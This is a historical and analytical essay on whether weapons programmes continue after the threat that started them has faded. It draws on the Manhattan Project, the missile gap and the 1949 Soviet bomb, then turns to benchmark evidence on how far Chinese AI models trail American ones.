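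The search for the ore closed the last serious gap in the evidence about Germany, and it also kept more than a thousand tons of uranium from the Soviet Union. The record of the search cannot by itself show which purpose mattered more, and the same is true of the enlargement of Alsos in January 1945. Some German nuclear material still reached the Soviet Union. According to *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, such material disappeared after the surrender into American and Soviet collections or onto the black market.

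Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains the secrecy of 1945 and the scramble for German uranium better than it explains the pace at Los Alamos. Groves wrote in April that the United States would be much safer if it continued to lead in atomic weapons, and James Byrnes, who became Truman's secretary of state that summer, opposed sharing any atomic research with the Russians. These were reasons to own the bomb and keep others from getting it, but they do not explain why it had to be ready by August. The war with Japan already gave American leaders a reason to hurry, though some historians argue that they wanted to impress the Soviet Union by using the bomb before the war ended.

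### Money and reputations

The Manhattan Project had first claim on American industry. During some periods it used more top-priority ratings for scarce goods than all other military and civilian programmes combined. Members of Congress wanted to know what the country was getting in return. Senator Truman asked to investigate in 1944, and when Stimson refused, Truman wrote to him that the War Department would be responsible for any waste. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, predicted that Congress would not investigate the project if it succeeded, but would investigate nothing else if it failed.

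Makhijani concludes that by late 1944 the project "was unstoppable". One of his main pieces of evidence is a letter of 3 March 1945 in which Byrnes, then in charge of war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt of "relentless investigation and criticism" if the project failed. But in the rest of the letter, Byrnes sought a check on the project's momentum. He observed that even eminent scientists may continue a project rather than admit that it has failed, suggested that it might be possible to go on at a reduced scale, and proposed a review by outside scientists. He was worried about whether the bomb would work, and did not ask whether the country still needed it.

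Byrnes was describing escalation of commitment. In an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976, 240 business students played an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund first, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. When the chosen part did badly, the students who had made the choice gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million. People apparently spent more to justify their own decisions.

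In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether an airline should keep developing an aircraft that radar could not detect, after a competitor had begun selling a better one. When the airline had already spent 90 per cent of the budget, 85 per cent of participants said it should spend the rest. When it had spent nothing so far, only 17 per cent said it should spend the same sum on the same aircraft. The earlier spending changed most people's answers even though it could not make the aircraft more useful.

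Like the students in Staw's experiment who were responsible for the earlier decision, Groves, Bush and Stimson had backed the project, and its failure would have damaged all of them. But the bomb still had a use against Japan, unlike the airline's aircraft, which was worthless by the time of the decision. Truman's case also counts against escalation as the main cause. He had not approved the spending, had suspected waste, and would have lost little by exposing it, yet he let the work go on when he became president. This evidence is imperfect because he relied on advisers who had run the project for years.

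Within weeks of Japan's surrender in August 1945, the army closed the thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge and the older part of the electromagnetic plant, partly because a newer plant worked better and partly because it no longer needed every gram of uranium-235 at once. Hanford went on making plutonium. The pace of the work therefore depended partly on the war, but the project continued after Germany and then Japan had surrendered. By then the government wanted to keep its lead over other countries, and a report about one enemy could not have changed that aim.

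### Joseph Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat worked on the bomb because he thought an Allied weapon could deter Hitler from using a German one, and he left when that reason no longer applied. A Polish physicist who joined James Chadwick's laboratory in Liverpool in 1939, he had worried for months about whether to work on such a weapon. When Germany overran Poland that September, he took the idea of a deterrent to Chadwick. He reached Los Alamos in January 1944 as a member of the British team that Chadwick led.

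In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, Rotblat wrote that General Groves came to dinner in March 1944 at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was staying. According to Rotblat, Groves said that "the real purpose in making the bomb" was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. He became more uneasy after talking to Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West.

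Rotblat also concluded that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, the Germans could not be about to finish one. Los Alamos was still struggling with basic problems despite enormous resources, and any scientist there could have drawn the same inference. In 1942, by contrast, Compton and others had taken each American success as a sign that Germany might be succeeding too. Rotblat's inference was sounder because he knew by 1944 how much industry a bomb required, and he doubted that Germany could spare it during the war.

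Towards the end of 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he asked to leave. Intelligence officers at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick file in which they accused Rotblat of being a spy who planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against security rules. The file included dates that he could easily disprove, and the agents' chief admitted that it was worthless but still ordered him to tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

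Some details of this account are doubtful. Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, that Groves had described defeating the Russians as one purpose of the project, a much weaker claim than calling it the real one. Rotblat had also conceded in 1985 that he might not have the exact words. Groves may well have made a remark like this, since it agrees with his later statements about Russia, but it is poor evidence that he built the bomb mainly for use against the Soviet Union.

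Rotblat also told Sherwin that he learned about Germany from Chadwick in October 1944. Sherwin was surprised, because this was before Alsos reached Strasbourg, but Rotblat was certain of the month. The date is plausible, because British intelligence had been sceptical about a German bomb since late 1943, and Chadwick, who headed the British mission in Washington, heard things that people at the laboratory did not. If Rotblat was right, the Strasbourg papers played no part in his resignation, the most famous from the project.

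His motives may also have been more mixed than he suggested. His biographer, Brown, writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025) that the circumstances were "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, though "no less noble". Chadwick saw clear advantages in having him back in Liverpool, because he knew more about cyclotrons than anyone else in England and could help revive the department. He was also worried about his wife, whose last letter had come in December 1939. After the war he learned that she had died. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also describes papers that are inconsistent with parts of his story. None of this is good reason to doubt that the end of the German threat mattered to him, but it was probably not his only reason for leaving.

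Rotblat wondered why other scientists who had feared a German bomb did not leave as well. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He believed that most of his colleagues had no moral doubts and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He based this on conversations before he announced his departure and long after the war, so it is only an informed impression. The others also may not have known what he knew. Bethe and Seaborg still thought of Germany as the target, and Sherwin told Rotblat that the Alsos results reached Los Alamos much later. For many who stayed, fear of a German bomb may have remained a reason to continue until May 1945.

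### Protests at Los Alamos and Chicago

Robert Wilson, who led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat had worked, tried to get the laboratory to discuss the question openly. He put up notices for a meeting on "The Impact of the Gadget on Civilization", the gadget being the bomb. People who recalled the meeting dated it anywhere from late 1944 to the spring of 1945 and disagreed about how many came. Oppenheimer advised Wilson against holding it but attended, and won the argument. As Wilson remembered it, Oppenheimer said that the scientists should finish the bomb quickly because the world had to know about atomic weapons before the new United Nations took shape. Otherwise, governments would make peace without knowing about the weapons and then use them in the next war.

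This persuaded Wilson, and he went back to work. Oppenheimer had given the scientists a purpose for the bomb that depended on neither a German programme nor a war with Japan, so no intelligence report could have undermined it. In a documentary made decades later, Wilson said he could not understand why he had not left when Germany was defeated. He recalled that the idea "simply was not in the air" and that he knew of nobody who had suggested it. Rotblat, a member of Wilson's own group, had left five months earlier for almost exactly that reason, but the security officers had forbidden him to say so.

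Organised objections came from Chicago and concerned the use of the bomb more than its completion. In the *Franck Report* of 11 June 1945, James Franck and six colleagues urged the government not to attack Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island, and wanted international control of atomic weapons afterwards. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust such control required and start an arms race. Franck took the report to Washington and left it for Stimson, with a covering note from Compton objecting that it did not consider the lives a quick end to the war might save. On 16 June a scientific panel of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The committee advising Stimson then confirmed its recommendation to use the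 bomb without warning.

Groves criticized the Chicago group in 1963, saying that its members had finished most of their work on the Hanford reactors and had time for academic discussion, and that they were bitterly hostile to Germany but did not seem to feel the same about Japan. The last point is a fair description of people who had joined the project to stop Hitler. He argued that a demonstration of the bomb would have taken months to arrange and would have sacrificed surprise, which he thought essential to shocking Japan into surrender. He also claimed that hardly anyone had objected before Germany was defeated, remembering only two men with religious scruples, but Rotblat's case suggests that silence is weak evidence of agreement.

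Leo Szilard, who had signed the *Franck Report*, wrote a petition to Truman in July. In the final version, dated 17 July, he and 69 other Chicago scientists said they had worked on the bomb because they feared a German atomic attack, and that Germany's defeat had ended this danger. They asked the president not to use atomic bombs in the war unless the United States had published detailed terms for Japan's surrender and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted him to consider his moral responsibilities before deciding.

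Szilard's petition is the plainest wartime statement that the original reason for the project had gone, but it contained no request to stop the work. In a poll that month of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory, where opposition was strongest, only 3 wanted to keep the bomb secret and not use it in the war. The largest group, 69, favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Very few people even there thought that the end of the German threat was a reason to withhold the bomb.

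Szilard sent the petition through official channels, as Compton advised. It passed from Compton to Groves's deputy and then to Groves. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's office on 1 August, after the order to drop the first bomb had gone out on 25 July. Truman was still in Europe and probably never saw it.

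## The missile gap and the first Soviet bomb

The Manhattan Project is a poor test of whether a programme can continue after the threat that started it has gone, because American leaders still had a war with Japan to win in 1945. The missile gap is a better test, because there was no second enemy against whom the United States obviously needed the missiles. From 1957 to 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. ICBMs are rockets that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had very few, but the United States went on to build about a thousand.

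### The bomber gap

The missile forecasts grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American air attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet bomber that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence assumed the Soviet Union had about twice as many as the attachés had counted. Its analysts also guessed at the Moscow factory's floor space and shifts, and made guesses about a second factory that did not yet exist. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies, predicted as many as 500 bombers within four or five years.

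The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, describes how economists at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) found the error. The tail numbers in photographs of the Bison bombers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore making the bombers in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed, and its output was about half the estimate.

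The economists won this argument in late 1957, largely because a new threat had appeared. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence kept the figure of 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The agencies had corrected their belief about what the Soviet Union was building but still believed it wanted a force large enough to destroy American bombers on the ground.

### Sputnik and the forecasts

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. On 7 November a panel of outside experts led by H. Rowan Gaither reported to the National Security Council. The *Gaither Report* (1957) stated that by 1959 the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, might be "almost completely vulnerable" to Soviet missiles. Five days later American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could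 have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

The first good evidence against this forecast was the small number of Soviet missile tests, which American radar could detect. By the summer of 1958 there had been six. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, estimated that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use, so six were hard to reconcile with a forecast of 100 Soviet missiles by 1959 or 1960. Lanphier concluded that CIA staff were hiding tests from their director, Allen Dulles, and told Senator Stuart Symington, who hoped to run for president. Dulles ordered an investigation, which found nothing to support the claim. Over the next several months he and his staff came to think that the forecast was wrong. Lanphier, whose company stood to gain if the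 Soviet force was large, had rejected the evidence instead.

The agencies gave up their forecast slowly. In August 1959 a panel of missile experts, which had expected 30 to 40 tests by then, counted 25 and judged that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. The agencies accepted this, but in February 1960 they still forecast 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter describe the subsequent search for launch sites in a CIA history that Bird and Bird also reprint. By April a working group had studied about 95 suspected sites and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to half a million construction workers, and there was no sign of them.

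The Air Force replied that the agencies were missing the evidence. This objection was reasonable in 1960, because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights over it ended when the Soviets shot one down on 1 May. The August estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes.

### The estimates of June and September 1961

Satellites made a thorough search possible. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and British, told them that Khrushchev's claims about his missiles were a bluff.

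*Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, the CIA's estimate of 7 June 1961, put Soviet strength at 50 to 100 launchers, although the agencies had still not confirmed a single site outside the test range. They wrote that either the Soviets had hidden their sites in areas the satellites had not covered or there were few sites to find, and "we cannot be sure which is the case". They based their figure largely on a sense of the programme's pace and a guess at how much they had missed. Army and Navy intelligence thought there were only "a few" launchers. The head of Air Force intelligence believed there were at least 120, because he thought Soviet leaders wanted clear military superiority. He attributed the lack of evidence to Soviet secrecy and poor coverage.

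By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half the area where missiles were most likely to be. The June figure implied 10 to 15 working launch complexes, so a search of half the area should have found at least five. The analysts had found five confirmed or possible complexes, but thought perhaps only one of them was working. Their *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) of 21 September, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, cut the estimated total to between 10 and 25 launchers.

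The table shows how the figures for mid-1961 fell. The first row comes from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), which repeats the previous year's forecasts.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | agreed with majority | about 50 |

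Once they had good photographs, the agencies could also forecast well. In September 1961 they expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and CIA analysts later put the true number at 91. The Air Force had expected about 250.

### Four Soviet missiles and forty American ones

In a popular version of this story, associated with Daniel Ellsberg, the Soviets had four missiles and the United States had about forty. In 1961 Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. In an interview with The Real News Network, he recalled seeing a new estimate at the Pentagon that September and learning that the Soviets had four ICBMs. The American Prospect (1994) also attributes the figure of four to a 1961 estimate.

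The September estimate gives 10 to 25 launchers, while the figure of four is a later and better count. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63, October 18* (1963) states that the Soviets had limited their first type of ICBM to "four launchers at one complex", and Parkinson and Potter also give four as the true number for mid-1961. Ellsberg was therefore right about the Soviet force but probably wrong about what the agencies believed that September, unless he saw a different paper. The count of four seems to leave out the test range, which might have been able to fire a few missiles at the United States.

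The published text of the September estimate contains no count of American missiles. In the interview, Ellsberg uses the figure of 40 only for the Soviet force. He says the estimate was 40 to 60 at the time of the 1962 missile crisis, and that another writer's figure of 40 for 1961 was ten times too high. Forty is plausible for the American force, since it lies between the 24 missiles planned for 1960 and the 65 planned for 1961, but those figures come from a 1957 plan rather than a count. The ratio of ten to one may be about right. The estimates show that the feared Soviet lead did not exist, but they do not show that officials knew the ratio at the time.

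### Who changed their minds

The CIA's analysts changed their view the most, from supporting a forecast of 500 missiles to estimating at most 25 launchers. Air Force intelligence more than halved its figure between June and September, though it remained the highest. Some officers at the Strategic Air Command held out longer. Ellsberg said he was told in August 1961 that its commander, General Thomas Power, believed the Soviets had 1,000 ICBMs. The command's intelligence officers had earlier given briefings on missiles supposedly hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Anyone who believed those briefings had little reason to change their mind when satellites found no launch sites.

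President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap from early on. In 1958 he asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and learned how much of it had rested on assumptions about factories. John Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, but his administration soon dropped it. According to Military Wiki, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who firmly believed in the gap, examined satellite photographs themselves in January 1961 and found no launchers. The next month McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort, an admission that must have been easier with the election over.

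Secrecy delayed the correction for people outside this circle. When Symington told Eisenhower in August 1958 that the CIA was misleading him, Eisenhower could not cite what he knew from the U-2 without revealing that the plane existed. Dulles told senators in January 1960 that the Air Force expected a much larger Soviet force than the other agencies did, so Kaplan's claim that nobody in the Senate knew how widely the agencies disagreed is too strong. But Dulles could not show the senators most of the evidence.

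After 1958, the year the forecasts peaked, the CIA stopped sending the national estimates to RAND, and RAND's analysts saw mainly Air Force figures. They thought they were being cautious when they studied attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, because they did not know that some agencies expected only 50. Ellsberg learned of the new estimate through a security breach and felt unable to tell his RAND colleagues, most of whom were not cleared to know about the satellites.

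The public learned the main point sooner than his account suggests. On 25 September, four days after the estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, reported that the maximum was now "well under 50".

### Why the American force still grew

McNamara's memorandum to Kennedy on missile forces, held by the National Security Archive as *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961), is dated 23 September, two days after the new estimate. He asked for 150 of the new Minuteman ICBMs and six submarines armed with Polaris missiles in the next budget. He had sent a draft to the Air Force on 29 August, so the September dates do not by themselves show that he ignored the correction. But by the time he sent the draft, the agencies had already made their June cut, and he had doubted the gap for months.

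McNamara's reasons did not depend on a Soviet lead. Smith explained in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21* that McNamara rejected a small force that could only deter an attack, because deterrence might fail and the United States would then want to strike military targets. He also rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, LeMay (1961) objected that the plan was well below what the services had recommended. Taylor told Kennedy in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that the services thought the plan too small, while several of the president's own staff thought it too big.

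The United States eventually built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Ellsberg recalled McNamara saying that he could not justify more than about 400, but that he and Kennedy would be impeached if they built fewer than 1,000. Ellsberg also said that an economist advised Kennedy to use the programme to stimulate the economy in a recession. Ellsberg was speaking decades later, as a committed opponent of nuclear weapons, but the memoranda of 1961 confirm that McNamara was under pressure to build more. Ellsberg also cited Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on an official study of what the new estimates meant and said that the group considered only whether the planned American forces were adequate, not whether they were too large.

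The correction probably still helped McNamara to limit the Minuteman programme, although the American force remained far larger than the Soviet one. Ellsberg said that the Air Force had wanted as many as 10,000 Minuteman missiles, which would have been harder to refuse if the Soviet Union had seemed to have hundreds of its own. Bird and Bird credit the September estimate with giving the government its first sound basis in more than seven years for planning weapons purchases.

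Later in the 1960s the agencies made the opposite mistake and underestimated Soviet ICBM deployment. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, they failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. McNamara's department noted in a draft memorandum, *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), that by December 1966 the Soviets were deploying protected ICBMs faster than the previous year's estimate had predicted. One reason, the CIA's *Watching the Bear* suggests, is that analysts almost never considered that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American ones. The American build-up may therefore have helped create the race that the United States had wrongly feared in 1957, though Soviet leaders had other reasons to want more missiles.

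### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence agencies had considered 1953 the most probable date, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. Groves had predicted that it would take the Soviets 20 years, and President Truman thought they would "never" match the American achievement.

Houghton blames the failure mainly on organisation. Jackson explains in *Book Review Roundtable* that Houghton credits the success of the effort against Germany to its centralisation under Groves. But the Alsos Mission and the OSS both closed in the autumn of 1945. At the start of 1947 a civilian commission took over the Manhattan Project, and most of Groves's intelligence staff soon moved to the new central intelligence organisation. After that, nobody had his combination of money, authority and detailed knowledge of how to make a bomb.

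This can only be part of the explanation, because the Soviet Union was also much harder to investigate. Even Groves could not have sent an Alsos Mission into Soviet laboratories in 1948.

With so little evidence from inside the Soviet Union, analysts relied on the two programmes they knew, the American and the German. Both seemed to show that industry was the main obstacle to building a bomb, and Americans generally had a low opinion of Soviet industry, much of which the war had destroyed.

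But to predict a date as late as 1953, an analyst had to assume that the Soviets would need more than twice as long as the Americans. The United States tested a bomb three years and one month after Roosevelt approved the move to production. The Soviet crash programme began in August 1945 and took four years. At the American pace, it would have produced a bomb in September 1948.

The Soviets also had less to discover. Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given them details of the American plutonium bomb.

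Keith Brewer, who had worked at Oak Ridge during the war, later became the head of naval intelligence. According to Kaplan, he could not believe that any other nation could repeat what he and his colleagues had done, and for years after 1949 he refused to accept that the Soviets had tested a bomb. This was the opposite of the mirror-imaging of 1942, because Brewer took American success as a reason to think nobody else could succeed.

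His office's missile estimates were also among the most accurate in 1960 and 1961. Analysts in other offices discounted its low figures partly because of his record on the bomb and because the Navy competed with the Air Force for money. A habit of underrating the Soviet Union had led to a bad mistake about the 1949 bomb, and it may have helped produce a nearly correct missile estimate for 1961. A forecaster's success in one famous case is therefore weak evidence of good judgement.

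Alarming news changed American programmes much faster than reassuring news did. Five months after the Soviet test, Truman ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik, the government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The reassuring news of 1944 and 1961 led to no comparable cutbacks. These are only four cases, and each decision had other causes, but they suggest that the order in which evidence arrives matters, because a false alarm can start a programme that a later correction will not stop.

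### How often such estimates are wrong

The German bomb, the missile gap and the Soviet test cannot show how often intelligence agencies misjudge their rivals, because historians remember these cases for mistakes that had large consequences. Correct reports that a country had no programme attract much less attention. A single forecast is also hard to mark as right or wrong. A general who gives himself a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses may have judged badly or been unlucky. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to check across many judgements whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

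The political scientist Alex Bollfrass compared American, British, and West and East German intelligence estimates of nuclear programmes during the Cold War. Writing for Good Authority, he reports that the American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while half of the German ones were wrong. From the 1960s on, underestimates of a country's progress were ten times as common as overestimates. Larger and more complex programmes were harder to judge, and extra information about them did not seem to make up for the difficulty.

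By these figures, the missile gap was an unusual kind of error and the surprise of 1949 a more typical one, though Bollfrass studied the spread of nuclear weapons, not the size of missile forces. The high success rate he found may also overstate the agencies' skill, because many countries never came close to building a bomb and were easy to judge correctly. The abstract of *Misunderestimation* (2006), another comparative study, is less favorable to American intelligence. It describes an "uneven record" in which American intelligence overestimated some countries and underestimated others.

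If Bollfrass is right about the direction of the errors, an official who receives a negative finding has some reason to suspect that the agency has missed something. But the ten-to-one ratio only compares underestimates with overestimates, and doesn't show how often estimates are wrong. If 5 per cent of all estimates were wrong, about 4.5 per cent would be too low and about 0.5 per cent too high, so most reports that a country has made little progress would still be correct.

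## What is known about an AI race between the United States and China

In Strasbourg in 1944, Goudsmit found that Germany had no serious bomb programme. No similar finding about China is possible, because China has capable AI laboratories, and anyone with enough hardware can download their best models and test them. This is the main difference between the two cases. People still dispute whether the Chinese state is running a crash programme for AGI, and what a country would gain by developing it first.

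The evidence on the four parts of a racing belief is very uneven. Many testers have measured how close China is to the United States. Much less is known about how hard the Chinese state is trying and what it wants, and claims about the value of winning rest almost entirely on argument.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most published comparisons are between open-weight models and closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own services. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American, so these comparisons are a fair guide to the gap between the two countries. They are only approximate because some Chinese models are also closed.

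In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight and closed models using an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into a single score. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed models.

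The measured lag can vary by weeks depending on the date chosen, because a model's lag grows by a day every day until a better model replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), customers could already use the model on 23 October, when the lag was 52 days.

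The choice of tests matters more. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared two indexes using the earlier Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. The model was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on an Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the index of Epoch AI, a research group. Artificial Analysis decides beforehand how much each test counts, and it gave 58 per cent of the weight to short coding problems and to tasks that a model carries out on its own over many steps. Epoch AI estimates how difficult each test is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. By extending past trends, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's.

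Epoch AI's method comes from school examinations, where it is called item response theory. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, uses a simple version of it. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success are then e^(θ − δ), so a given difference in capability between two models multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI sets its scale so that a 200-point increase in capability triples the odds.

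CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, in April and gave it 800 points, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI put the lag at eight months because DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

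DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only two months. Two software tests show how both estimates could have been reported honestly. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, DeepSeek's model scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its questions may get into the training data, so PortBench is probably the better guide to how the models perform on new work. The gap may also be wider on PortBench because it requires skills that DeepSeek's model lacks.

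CAISI is not neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip export rules. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and other researchers have found a similar pattern. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

Cybersecurity has had the closest attention, because a model that can find flaws in software can also help attackers. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

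| Who measured | Model | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | General index (Epoch AI) | 4.4–5.3 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some tests private | 8 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

None of these testers found a Chinese model in the lead. The strongest claim of parity comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which says the gap "has effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that the top American model led by 2.7 per cent in March, and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. But a small percentage gap can amount to months. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 8 per cent below the leader and three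 months behind. On Epoch AI's index, however, every leading model from 2023 to at least the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14.

It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. The British cybersecurity results suggest that it was shrinking until at least the middle of 2026. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, which does not suggest that the gap was shrinking.

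All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A government worried about losing its lead wants to know how long the follower will take to match today's best model, which can be much longer. In July scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would need about 11 months from April 2026 to match Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, on Epoch AI's index. The estimate for Moonshot alone was eight to nine months.

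On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scores about the same as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was available by 23 October, scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index, so matching it took at most four and a half months. This does not refute the forecast of 11 months, because Chinese models do worse on Epoch AI's index, but it is a reason not to count on a lag that long.

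### What unreleased models hide

Developers use their models privately before they sell them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Anyone who measured the American lead from public models in March would have missed Mythos Preview. Such delays usually make the American lead look smaller than it is. In July, scaling01 suspected that Kimi K3 seemed so close to the leaders partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models. Anthropic released a stronger model, Fable 5.1, less than seven weeks after Kimi K3 appeared, though it is unclear whether it was ready in July.

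Chinese companies also withhold some capabilities. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured how well the model could write working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and reduced that ability before publishing the parameters. A cybersecurity test of the public version may therefore understate Moonshot's actual capabilities. The true gap could be larger or smaller than the published one. Because both sides keep their newest work private, an error of a few weeks or months is more likely than a hidden Chinese lead.

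Public tests cannot rule out a secret government model. Training one would still require chips, and the supply of chips is the best available evidence of the scale of China's effort.

### Whether China is making an all-out effort

The Chinese state spends heavily on AI. Analysts at Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that AI capital spending in China could reach $98 billion that year, with more than half of it from the government. At a Politburo meeting that April, Xi Jinping called for China to use its "new whole-nation system" to develop AI. China built its atomic bomb under the original whole-nation system. By comparison, private AI investment in the United States came to $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The two figures measure different things, but they make it hard to argue that China is outspending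 the United States.

Heavy spending alone does not amount to a crash programme for AGI, which would direct the money at that one goal. In its October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan, the Chinese Communist Party came closer to such a programme for chips. It called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and several other fields. AI was not on that list, although elsewhere in the proposals the Party called for progress in AI's basic theory and core technology and for a better supply of computing power.

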